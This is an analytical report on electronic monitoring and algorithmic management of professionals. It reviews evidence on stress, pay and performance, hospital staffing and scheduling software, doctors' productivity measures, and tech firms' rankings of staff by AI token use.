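The phone calls were probably the best three hours of her week. She found that one office had entered a batch of claims twice, so the company was about to set aside money for claims that did not exist. The correction appears in the file as one changed number.

One employer's formula gives 60 points for active hours and 40 for finished documents, each in proportion to the team average. One employee had 26 active hours and finished 3 documents, while her team of eight averaged 32 hours and 5 documents. Her score is 60 × 26/32 + 40 × 3/5, or about 73, compared with 100 for someone at the team average.

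Helping her colleague lowered her score in two ways. If she had spent those four hours at her own keyboard, and he had finished two fewer documents without her help, she would have had 30 active hours against a team average of 32.5 and 3 documents against an average of 4.75, for a score of about 81. Scores like this give people a reason not to help new colleagues. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) found that employees managed by algorithms were less inclined to help colleagues than employees managed by people.

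If every week looked like this one, and the firm gave a 3% raise to anyone with a score of at least 80 and 1% to everyone else, she would earn 2,200 less in the first year than with the higher raise, on a salary of 110,000. Because later raises would build on the lower salary, she would be about 11,700 worse off over five years even if she got 3% every year from then on. A manager who knew about the phone calls could overrule the score, but he would have to justify that to a boss who can also see the score.

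Software that transcribes calls and reads documents would record more of her useful work. It might detect the duplicated claims and credit her for finding them. But it would also record how she found them, so the more fairly the employer measured her work, the more of her method it would have on file.

### Effort and stress

Siegel and colleagues pooled correlations from 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis of 63 studies of electronic monitoring at work. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs, but they performed no better. They also reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed or wasting the firm's resources, which employers often install monitoring to prevent.

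| Outcome | All studies (95% interval) | Laboratory | Workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Only one study | Not compared |

These are small effects. If an employer monitored half of a group, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored person was more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. With the workplace figure of 0.16, it would be about 63%. But Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with stress varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring goes with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings.

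How employers use monitoring data seems to matter more than whether they collect it. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress in studies where the system gave workers feedback, compared with −0.02 where it gave none. Its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25 when combined with performance targets and −0.08 without them. Feedback and targets are a normal part of performance reviews, so the analyst with a score of 73 probably faces more stress than the overall average suggests. Neither feedback nor targets clearly improved performance.

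Ravid and colleagues reached similar conclusions in another meta-analysis in 2023, which covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

Much of this research is a poor guide to professional work today. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, and workplace research has concentrated on call centres, where the work is highly standardised. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Only three workplace studies were experiments. One of them studied airline captains, who are closer to the professionals discussed here, and found that they saved fuel mainly when they had a target to meet. Fuel use is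 unusually easy to measure, and captains can influence it.

Some individual studies do find better performance. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave (2014) used data on call-centre staff over time and found that call quality was better when assessments were closer together. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) surveyed 223 employees in China twice and linked monitoring to better performance, partly because monitored staff had more confidence in their own ability. Neither study assigned monitoring at random, so staff may have performed better because they had good managers who also monitored them more.

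Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, hired people in an online labour market and split them into high and low performers. They then randomly varied whether they monitored a worker and whether they justified the monitoring by her earlier productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but output fell when the employer gave no justification. This result may not apply to salaried staff, because online workers have little reason to protect a career with one client, while an analyst hoping for promotion might keep working hard even if she resented the software.

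### Working for an AI manager

Software can take over the manager's role as well as supply the data. *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them?* (2025), an article from the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a study in which people imagined a job with a fixed system of pay and monitoring. Half imagined an AI boss and half a human regional manager. People trusted the AI much less, even when it made exactly the same decisions.

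Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) reported five preregistered studies in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*. In one, 229 full-time American workers imagined that an algorithm had replaced their boss and expected other people to respect them less. In another, people felt worse about remote jobs under algorithmic management because they expected lower status. In two more, the researchers traced the expected loss of status to an assumption that algorithms can manage only simple work. People made this assumption more readily about others than about themselves.

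In the last study, 202 people thought up names for a coffee shop in Los Angeles. A program built on GPT-3, an early large language model, gave everyone the instructions, commented on a first attempt and scored a second one out of 50. Participants understood that the best fifth would earn a one-dollar bonus. Half believed their manager was a person, so any difference between the groups came from that belief. The group that knew about the algorithm rated their status in the company's eyes at 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.63 in the other group. They also felt less respectfully treated, at 4.95 compared with 5.49. Both differences were modest, at about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Before the task, people trusted the algorithm less than the supposed human, but afterwards the gap was no longer statistically significant.

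Jago and colleagues' finding could matter for bargaining, although they did not measure effort. A professional's pay depends partly on whether others think her work is difficult. If a rival employer assumes that anyone managed by software does simple work, it may offer her less. The study predates ChatGPT, though, and that assumption may be weaker now that many people have seen language models do difficult things.

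People's stated views of AI managers don't always match how they behave under them. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which online workers' performance, motivation and sense of fairness were much the same under AI and human managers. In a survey from the same research, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

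*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect on pay. In a workplace set up inside the video game Minecraft, 382 players each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The manager was a skilled human player, a human with advice from an AI, an AI that followed rules about how quickly players progressed, or an AI trained on ratings by people who had watched recorded games.

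| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workers themselves, before starting | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, had it counted |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI with rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet workers under it felt no less fairly treated and stayed motivated. Under human managers, people felt unfairly treated when they were rated below their own estimate of their skill, but they reacted less under this AI. Dong and colleagues think people see an algorithm's decision as impersonal and take less offence. The AI trained on ratings cut pay by 60%, and workers under it felt unfairly treated and lost motivation.

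The rule-based AI saved money mostly by almost never rating anyone as advanced. It was not clearly more likely than human managers to rate employees lower than they rated themselves, but it was much less likely to rate them higher. An underrated employee who hoped the software would identify her talent would have done badly. But nobody knows the correct ratings, and the human managers may have been too generous.

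Professional offices usually resemble the condition in which a human rates workers with AI advice. In that condition, workers again resented ratings below their own estimate, and their average pay was not clearly lower than when a human rated them without AI advice. A manager who has to deliver bad news in person may therefore protect pay, because staff react to her in ways they would not react to a program. However, the workers in the experiment could not talk to each other or negotiate, the job lasted about 40 minutes, and most of them were young men who play Minecraft. The results are better evidence of what people will tolerate than of what happens to salaries.

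### Working conditions across Europe

Surveys cover real jobs, but the workers in them aren't assigned software at random. In AIM-WORK, a survey of EU workers, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found clearly worse conditions among the 2% who faced every main kind of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. These workers had more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. Workers whose employers tracked their location and used software to direct them, a combination common in transport and mining, had the same problems. The combination common in offices, activity monitoring with algorithmic evaluation, had no significant link with worse conditions.

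This is mildly reassuring for professionals, but a survey can miss a small effect, and a low score could cost someone a raise without making her working day any worse.

*Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani, 2026), a European Commission working paper from July, used the same survey to look at individual practices. Overall, workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The strongest links were with software that directs how people carry out their tasks or sets their pace, and facing several practices tended to make conditions worse. Other practices had weaker links to poor conditions or were linked to better ones. Software directs professionals slightly less than it does the average worker, so many of them avoid the practices most strongly linked to poor conditions.

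Workers can also lose autonomy in one part of their job and keep it in another. Lu (2026), in *The algorithmic management paradox*, reviews research since 2015 and argues that these systems redistribute discretion unevenly. An analyst might still choose her forecasting method while software assigns her next forecast.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani also found large differences between countries. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found the harmful links almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe, while conditions in Western countries were generally neutral. They conclude that labour-market institutions are key to preventing harm, which fits Doellgast and Marsden's comparison of call centres. But eastern and western workplaces also differ in industry, wages and management habits, and a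 single survey cannot easily separate the effects of these from those of unions or law.

Correlations alone cannot show what the software causes. Suppose that monitoring has no effect on stress, which averages 60 out of 100 in 100 busy offices and 40 in 100 calm ones. If half of the busy offices and a fifth of the calm ones use monitoring, average stress is about 54 in the offices with monitoring and 48 in the rest, so monitored people would appear more stressed in a survey.

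The survey may also understate the harm, because people who could not bear the software may have left before it was taken. It may overstate the harm if stressed employees are more likely to notice that their employer is watching them. In the United States, workers under more intensive productivity monitoring are more anxious, more often need to work at unsafe speeds and are more likely to suffer a serious injury, according to LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*. Monitoring may not be the cause, however, since a dangerous workplace may monitor people closely as part of pushing them hard in every way.

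### Whether pay changes

No study appears to have followed salaried staff before and after their employer introduced monitoring, compared them with similar staff elsewhere, and reported what happened to wages, promotions or resignations. Firms may have the answer in their own records. For now, the evidence on pay consists of economic models and experiments such as the one in Minecraft.

Evidence on effort does not show whether monitoring lowers pay. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's wage model, better monitoring lowers employees' pay but does not change how much work they do. A meta-analysis that finds no change in performance fits this model, but it is equally consistent with no change in pay. Skott and Guy's model, in which closely watched workers put in more effort, fits the performance results less well.

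The better-measurement view predicts more effort, as long as the employer ties more of people's pay to the more accurate score. A study that adds monitoring but leaves pay unchanged cannot test this. The airline captains provide some support for the view, since they responded to a target on something their employer could measure well. The pooled studies with targets count against it, since performance did not improve. Targets are not the same as bonuses, though.

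The employer-power view has somewhat more support on working conditions, since more stress at the same salary is a loss for workers. But if performance does not rise either, the employer gains nothing from the extra stress, and monitoring may leave both sides worse off. Employers might still buy the software for other reasons, such as deciding whom to promote or capturing employees' know-how.

It is unclear whether these tools lead to more performance pay. *Digital technologies and performance incentives* (2024) argues that better measurement makes bonuses more practical, but that the same technology may replace both supervisors and the people they supervise, leaving fewer employees to motivate with bonuses. The paper uses a single survey of Swiss firms with ten or more employees, which can show whether firms with more technology pay more bonuses, but not whether any employee's pay rose or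 fell after the technology arrived.

### How to find out

Danish data could be used to measure how monitoring affects pay and hours. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study there of AI chatbots, which linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of employers and employees. The researchers compared how earnings changed where employers encouraged chatbot use more and where they encouraged it less. They found no effect on earnings or working hours, and could rule out effects larger than about 1%. The surveys, from 2023 and 2024, covered tools that workers use, not tools that watch them. Researchers could ask the same workers about monitoring and link the answers to the same records.

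Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose analysts at offices that install monitoring earn 100 on average beforehand and 103 two years later, while those at other offices go from 98 to 104. Pay rose by 3 at the monitored offices and by 6 at the others, so the estimated effect of monitoring is −3. This estimate is valid only if pay in both groups would have grown by the same amount without monitoring, which researchers can partly check by comparing pay growth in earlier years.

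Staggered adoption would make the comparison more convincing. If a bank installs the software in one city each year, pay in the offices still waiting shows what would probably have happened without it. The order would ideally be random, because starting with the worst-performing offices would make the software look harmful. Where firms refuse to randomise, a sudden change in the rules might help. Researchers used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study how software developers worked without it, and a court ruling that forced some employers to switch off monitoring could allow a similar test.

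The study would need about 250 monitored analysts and 250 others to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in average annual raises at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that raises have a standard deviation of 8 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 1,000 of each. Both numbers would be higher if whole offices adopt the software at once, since colleagues' raises tend to move together.

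If the wage model is right, comparing offices would still miss most of what happens to pay when a whole profession adopts the software. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare whole professions or regions with different shares of monitored staff, which requires much more data and makes it harder to rule out other explanations.

Researchers would also have to track people who leave, especially their next salaries, since monitoring may have affected them most. If analysts with high scores left for better-paid jobs more often than unmonitored analysts of similar ability, the score would probably have helped them prove their worth. If they stayed and got smaller raises than those unmonitored analysts, their employer would probably have kept most of the benefit.

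## Scheduling, staffing and productivity measures in hospitals

Hospitals are a good setting for studying whether professionals can still use their own judgement under algorithmic management. Hospital software both directs clinicians and measures their work, and researchers have studied its use in working wards and emergency departments, while comparable studies of offices are rare. Nurses and doctors also have a stronger reason than most employees to object to a wrong score, because it can harm a patient.

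US hospitals' use of predictive AI for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, according to an annual American Hospital Association survey cited in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026). The scheduling category may include patients' appointments as well as nurses' shifts.

### How many nurses a ward gets

Emergency departments usually set a basic nursing roster weeks ahead from average patient numbers, then call in "surge" nurses at short notice, often for much higher pay. Software can forecast demand at both points. In the system described in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the early forecast uses little more than the day of the week and the time of day. A second forecast, made a day before the shift, also uses the number of patients already in the department and the weather forecast,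 which cut the average error from 13.4% to 12.1%.

A ward's staffing needs depend more on how sick its patients are than on how many there are. Nurses or software therefore rate how much care each patient needs, and the hospital converts these acuity scores into nursing hours.

| Acuity | Patients | Hours per patient, higher weights | Total hours | Hours per patient, lower weights | Total hours |
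|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4 | 24 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 12 | 6 | 72 | 5 | 60 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 48 | 7 | 42 |
| Whole ward | 24 | 6 on average | 144 | 5 on average | 120 |

With the higher weights, the ward needs 144 nursing hours a day, which is six nurses on each 12-hour shift with four patients each. With the lower weights, it gets five nurses per shift with 4.8 patients each, so every nurse looks after a fifth more patients for the same pay. If a nurse costs the hospital $50 an hour, it saves $1,200 a day, or about $438,000 a year. Either staffing level would meet California's legal minimum of one nurse to five patients on general wards.

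The hospital could also get to 120 hours without changing the weights if the software rated all twelve medium patients as low. A nurse who sees only that five people are on the roster cannot tell whether the weights changed, the ratings changed or the patients really are less ill. If she could see the calculation, she might point out that three patients rated low need two people to turn them in bed. Rating those three as high would add 12 hours under the higher weights, enough for one more nurse on one of the day's two shifts. Without the weights and ratings, she can only make the common complaint that the ward feels short-staffed.

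Newer systems are designed to predict how patients' needs will change. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) describes a program that turns intensive-care patients' predicted risk of getting worse into a staffing target, with an allowance for uncertainty. In a simulated surge where extra nurses took two hours to arrive, the program left the unit short by 24 nurse-hours over a day, compared with 35 when managers waited for a shortage before reacting. The simulation doesn't show whether real patients do better.

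### Whose priorities the roster follows

Once a hospital knows how many nurses it needs, rostering software assigns individual nurses to shifts. The software must follow fixed rules, such as minimum rest, and balance conflicting goals, such as granting requests and avoiding overtime, using weights that people choose.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of manual rosters for 156 nurses at a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan with six months of rosters drawn up by an AI system. Four nurse managers and two information specialists set the system's priorities, giving a weight of 30% to an even workload, 25% to nurses' requests and only 10% to avoiding over- and understaffing. The time managers spent on each monthly roster fell from 32 hours to 6. The system met 88% of nurses' requests, up from 72%, and nurses' satisfaction rose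 from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

Novices gained the most, as their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%, the same as their share of the nurses. This is the best hospital evidence for employers' argument that software can be fairer than a manager. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* cites earlier research on favouritism in manual rosters, so manual scheduling was hardly neutral. However, the Taiwanese figures cover only 164 night shifts before the change and 179 after it. Eight departments must have worked far more than that in six months, so the figures describe only a selection of shifts. The study also had no comparison hospital.

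Shia and colleagues then reran the rosters with other weights. When they raised the weight on staffing efficiency to 30%, the program met 75% of requests, compared with 85% under the agreed weights in the same test, and spread the work less evenly. It still treated novices fairly under every setting. By changing a few weights that most nurses never see, a hospital could take back much of what nurses had gained while still advertising the software as fair.

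Nurses at this hospital received an explanation for each assignment. About half looked at the explanations regularly, and managers used them to answer complaints. The explanations showed how the weights produced a roster but did not give nurses a say in the weights. The oversight committee had 13 members, including eight nursing managers and one elected nurse. Nurses' performance evaluations also made up 35% of the "professionalism" score the program used to assign work.

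HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, has had a much worse reception for Timpani, a scheduling tool it developed with the data company Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a Wired investigation, which reported that about 130 of HCA's 190 locations had adopted the tool since 2023. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, requested 50 particular shifts over four months and got a different one more than half the time. Nurses also complained that Timpani scheduled too few experienced colleagues, especially on Sundays, and that they spent more time swapping and appealing shifts. In *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (2026), the trade journalist Twenter reported similar complaints from several locations. Some nurses said the software had given them six shifts in a row,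 according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

HCA replies that nursing leaders make the final decisions. Wired spoke to six nurses, and Retzloff is a union leader, so their accounts cannot show how common these problems are across 130 hospitals. HCA could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often its nursing leaders change Timpani's proposed schedules, and how often they do so because a nurse asked.

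### A forecast that nurses could turn down

Sellers of staffing software mostly promise hospitals lower costs. Landi (2026), in *Vitalize secures $31M to scale AI-powered operating system for hospital staffing*, describes a start-up that offers to reduce hospitals' reliance on overtime and agency nurses. Hospitals have good reasons to want this, but many nurses use overtime and agency shifts to earn more than their basic pay.

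Hu and colleagues piloted their forecasts in a large American emergency department to test whether forecasts save money. The department had about 21 nurses at any time before the pilot, including 10 surge nurses, and between 18 and 19 during it, including 7.5 surge nurses. After allowing for patient numbers and other differences, nursing costs were $162 an hour lower, or $1.4 million a year. Patients waited 33 minutes on average, up from 29. Neither their total time in the department nor the share who left without being seen changed significantly.

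The forecast probably accounts for less of the saving than it seems to. Over 69 days, the department had on average 3.5 fewer nurses than the software recommended. If those days were typical of the pilot, its recommendation was about 22 nurses, one more than the department had used before. Much of the saving may therefore have come from unfilled shifts. For day shifts, nursing leaders reported following the recommendation only 17% of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 41% of the time. Each missing nurse was associated with about two more minutes of waiting. The number of nurses with more than five years' experience also fell from 18 to 13, but a before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot establish why.

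The nurses in this pilot could refuse shifts, which many of HCA's nurses say they cannot do. The software recommended how many surge nurses to schedule, but nurses still had to accept the shifts. Hu and colleagues suggest that hospitals might have to pay more for shifts at short notice. In that case, a more accurate forecast could strengthen nurses' position, because it would show how short-staffed the hospital was. When the program assigns the shift instead, a nurse who doesn't want it has to find a swap or file an appeal, and she bears the consequences of a bad forecast.

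### Single shifts sold through apps

A hospital or nursing home that cannot fill a shift can also post it on an app with the time, place and hourly rate, and nurses whose licences the app has checked can take it. Some apps let nurses bid against each other by naming the rate they would accept. Many keep a reliability score that falls when a nurse cancels late, and a low score can make it harder to get good shifts. Nurses who work this way get little of the help that permanent staff get from colleagues who know the ward.

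These apps give a permanent nurse a better outside option, because she can earn money elsewhere on Thursday night without quitting, but they also give the hospital a better fallback, because it can replace her for that shift. In the bargaining formula, if both improve by $4 an hour, the effects cancel out when β is 0.5. When β is 0.7, which might describe a well-organised ward, she loses $1.60 an hour. As in the analyst's case, the strongest bargainers lose most. The apps could also weaken a strike.

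### Counting doctors' work

American hospitals often measure doctors' work in relative value units, or RVUs. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, assigns each medical service a number of units based on the time, skill and effort it takes, and many employers base part of a doctor's pay on her total. Hospitals also track how long visits last. Electronic record systems log the hours doctors spend on notes and messages, including time spent on them at home in the evening.

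The units credited for a visit do not always rise in proportion to its length. Suppose a 15-minute visit earns 1.3 units and a 30-minute one 1.9, and the employer pays $50 a unit. Six hours of short visits earn a doctor $1,560, and six hours of long ones earn $1,140. A doctor who takes time to find out why a patient has stopped taking his tablets therefore earns less, even though nobody has forbidden her to do so. This is the multitasking problem in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

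RVUs have an advantage over most employers' scores because other hospitals understand them. Medicare sets the scale for the whole country, so a doctor who produced 6,000 units last year can quote that number to a rival hospital and compare its offer with published pay surveys. An analyst with a 4.2 on a private dashboard lacks such a portable record. Figures on how quickly emergency doctors treat patients are harder to compare between hospitals. TeamHealth's *The quiet gaps in ED performance data*, a page from a medical staffing company, notes that many hospitals keep such data private and that even their own leaders struggle to find comparisons.

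Comparing doctors with their colleagues can raise their productivity without any bonus. Song, Tucker and colleagues (2015), in *Public Relative Performance Feedback in Complex Service Systems*, used three years of records from two emergency departments. Both had privately told doctors how their speed compared with their colleagues', until one began to show everyone's results by name. In the published version, *Closing the Productivity Gap*, this change was associated with a 10.9% rise in doctors' productivity. The lowest-ranked doctors improved most, quality of care did not fall, and doctor turnover did not rise. Song and colleagues think the gain came mainly from doctors learning whose methods to copy, and less from shame at being ranked last. Because the study covered only two departments, another change at either one could account for some of the gain.

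The ranking benefited patients and the slower doctors, but the fastest doctors lost part of their advantage. Colleagues could see from the ranking whose habits were worth learning, so the hospital captured the fastest doctors' know-how without any AI and then depended less on them. Neither version of the study measured whether those doctors' later raises suffered.

*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the case of Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist. She adjusted medicines for people with diabetes, heart disease and other long-term conditions, and often needed interpreters. Her employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long. Managers told her to spend less time with patients. She went on medical leave and volunteered with other pharmacists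 to organise a union. She says the employer ended her job after the leave.

That is her account, and the employer may see it differently, but the timing could mislead. If an appointment takes 20 minutes without an interpreter and 35 with one, a pharmacist who needs an interpreter for a tenth of her patients averages 21.5 minutes, and one who needs an interpreter for half of them averages 27.5. The second looks 28% slower while working at the same pace. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, the employer should record whether there was an interpreter, which would take almost no effort. Duong was in a weak position to insist on this. Her objections came up in an individual appraisal, and she said her colleagues mostly did not follow when she spoke up.

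### Badges that record hand washing

Most research on office monitoring finds no gain in performance, but one hospital study is an important exception. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2015), Staats, Dai and colleagues studied badges that recorded whether caregivers used a sanitiser dispenser when they should have, using more than 20 million observations from 71 units in 42 hospitals. The units switched the badges on at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from general trends in hand hygiene.

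UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that staff used the hand-washing dispensers 28.4 times per bed per day just before the badges arrived and 46 times at launch. Use did not change among staff without badges. Among staff with badges, it kept growing until the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring. Use rose more in units where colleagues already took hand washing seriously.

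Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Hand washing there fell below its level before the badges were introduced. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that fear of punishment had replaced people's own motivation, so neither remained once the badges were gone. She adds that the researchers cannot test this with their data. The units may also have dropped the badges because something else was going wrong.

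If Dai is right, monitoring can use up some of the professional commitment that employers used to get for nothing, which makes it hard to return to unmonitored work. A low score can also reflect a nurse's schedule. In a related study of more than 4,000 caregivers, the same team found that people washed their hands on 43% of occasions at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end. A nurse whom the rostering software gives several long shifts in a row would therefore tend to get a lower badge score through no fault of her own. Monitoring is already common in American hospitals. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of nursing professionals described some tracking of their behaviour.

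### Overriding the software

Hospital software usually leaves the final decision to a person, at least formally. In Hu and colleagues' pilot, nursing leaders could depart from the recommendation, giving a reason each time through an emailed link. Some called in extra nurses because they expected a busier day than the software predicted. HCA assigns the decision to nursing leaders, but the nurses who spoke to Wired felt that the software made it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the schedule and finds nobody.

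Both descriptions of HCA could be accurate, because a manager may have the authority to add a nurse and still seldom use it. One extra nurse for a 12-hour shift costs $600 at $50 an hour. That sum is charged to the manager's budget for the month, but no record shows the fall or infection the nurse prevented. Park and Newbold similarly argue that a program set to cut evening labour costs while keeping recorded indicators within range may succeed and still harm patients whose decline the indicators miss. They want hospitals to treat oversight as work and employ enough people to do it.

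Overriding an AI alert takes a nurse time and sometimes loses her goodwill. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, where about a third tended to resist AI alerts and a quarter tended to trust them too much. Tiredness from too many alerts was most strongly linked to an intention to override them, and the link was weaker in teams where people felt safe to speak up. This single survey measured intentions, so it is weak evidence of what nurses do when an alert appears. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, reports that Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, has argued for giving bedside nurses a say in how hospitals use such tools. In the United States, however, a nurse with enough authority over other people's work may count as a supervisor in labour law and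 lose her right to union protection.

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but a nurse also answers to her licensing board and can lose the right to practise. Wells and Park found that nurses often have to work with new AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. If a nurse with five patients misses signs that one is getting worse, the chart shows her name but not the acuity weights that led to her being assigned the fifth patient. Park and Newbold add that much scheduling and documentation software is not regulated as a medical device, so the safeguards for devices do not cover it. In Texas, a nurse who thinks an assignment would breach her duty to patients can ask for a formal review, which partly protects her licence and job.

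On this evidence, clinicians have kept more of their judgement about individual patients than of their influence over how many patients they have. A doctor can still run a long appointment and a nurse can still dismiss an alert, with some negative consequences, but hardly any of them can change a staffing weight. Nurses have started to seek more influence collectively, through clauses in union contracts and through protests. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) announced one that HCA nurses had called in Tampa for 2 December.

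An experiment could test the value of nurses' influence over staffing. A hospital chain could randomly choose half of its wards, show nurses there the acuity weights and ratings, and let each shift's charge nurse call in one extra colleague without approval. If charge nurses mostly did so when patients turned out to be sicker than the software had rated them, and those wards had fewer falls or resignations than the others, the hospitals would have been losing useful knowledge by leaving them out. If the extra nurses made no difference to patients, managers would have a better case for trusting the score.

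## Usage rankings and recorded work in software teams

Software companies record almost everything their engineers produce, whereas a hospital has no record of the fall that an extra nurse prevented. The version-control system stores each code change with its author, the time and the lines added or removed. The ticket system records when a task started and finished, review software keeps colleagues' comments, and automatic tests show whether a change broke anything. If better records could solve the problem of judging professional work, software teams should have solved it already.

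Some companies once counted the lines of code each engineer wrote. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, explains that the measure fell out of favour because engineers could pad the count with standard or throwaway code, and because the best engineers may solve a problem with hardly any code. An engineer who replaces 400 tangled lines with 40 clear ones makes the program easier to maintain, but this measure puts her output at minus 360 lines. The log records what she changed, but not how hard the problem was or whether it was worth solving.

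AI coding tools have made line counts even less useful, since an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) can write a thousand lines in minutes. In 2025 and 2026, some companies instead began measuring how much their engineers used AI.

### Ranking staff by tokens

The rankings usually counted tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model processes, each about four characters long. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that a Meta employee built Claudeonomics, a dashboard that tracked the token use of the company's more than 85,000 staff. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million per employee.

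At four characters per token, the average employee's 700 million tokens come to around 500 million words, more than anyone could write or read in a month. Agents probably processed most of them, since an agent may reread the same files at every step. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, as many as 400 average colleagues. Gergely estimates that the whole month would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps more than $100 million after the discounts Meta probably gets. At $100 million, the cost is nearly $1,200 per employee.

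Claudeonomics was unofficial, but Meta also had an official dashboard of engineers' token use. In 2025 its head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more. Impact is not the same as usage, but an engineer who wants to show AI-driven impact will not want to rank near the bottom of a usage table.

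Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. One engineer suspected that careless AI-written code had caused some of the company's outages. At Microsoft, which had had a ranking since January, a fairly new engineer described asking the AI about things already in the documentation, which took ten times as long as looking them up. The engineer also had it build features nobody would use and do tasks that were quicker to do by hand. The engineer did all this to avoid standing out for using too little AI.

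Salesforce showed its engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, which one week was $100 on one AI coding tool and $70 on another. They could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed slightly above the average. They cannot all stay above it, because the average rises as they spend more. If every engineer spends 10% more each month than the previous month's average, spending triples in a year even if nobody has more work for the AI to do.

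A group of Amazon employees created KiroRank, which ranked staff by their activity in Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. In May the *Financial Times* reported that staff were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees said they thought managers watched it anyway, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. One employee who admitted cheating to 404 Media had cheated after managers said they were not using AI enough. According to Mediaweek, the criticism came in a performance review. Amazon's statement could still be accurate if managers' impressions of who used AI affected reviews but the ranking itself did not, though employees have no way to tell which affected theirs.

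These accounts come from a small number of mostly anonymous engineers, so they cannot show how common the gaming was. They are more convincing because engineers at four companies described similar tricks, and because the companies later responded as if the problem were real.

### The withdrawals

Claudeonomics went down two days after The Information, a technology news site, revealed it in early April. According to the notice on the dashboard, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked to. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) attributes the closure to concern that the ranking rewarded consumption.

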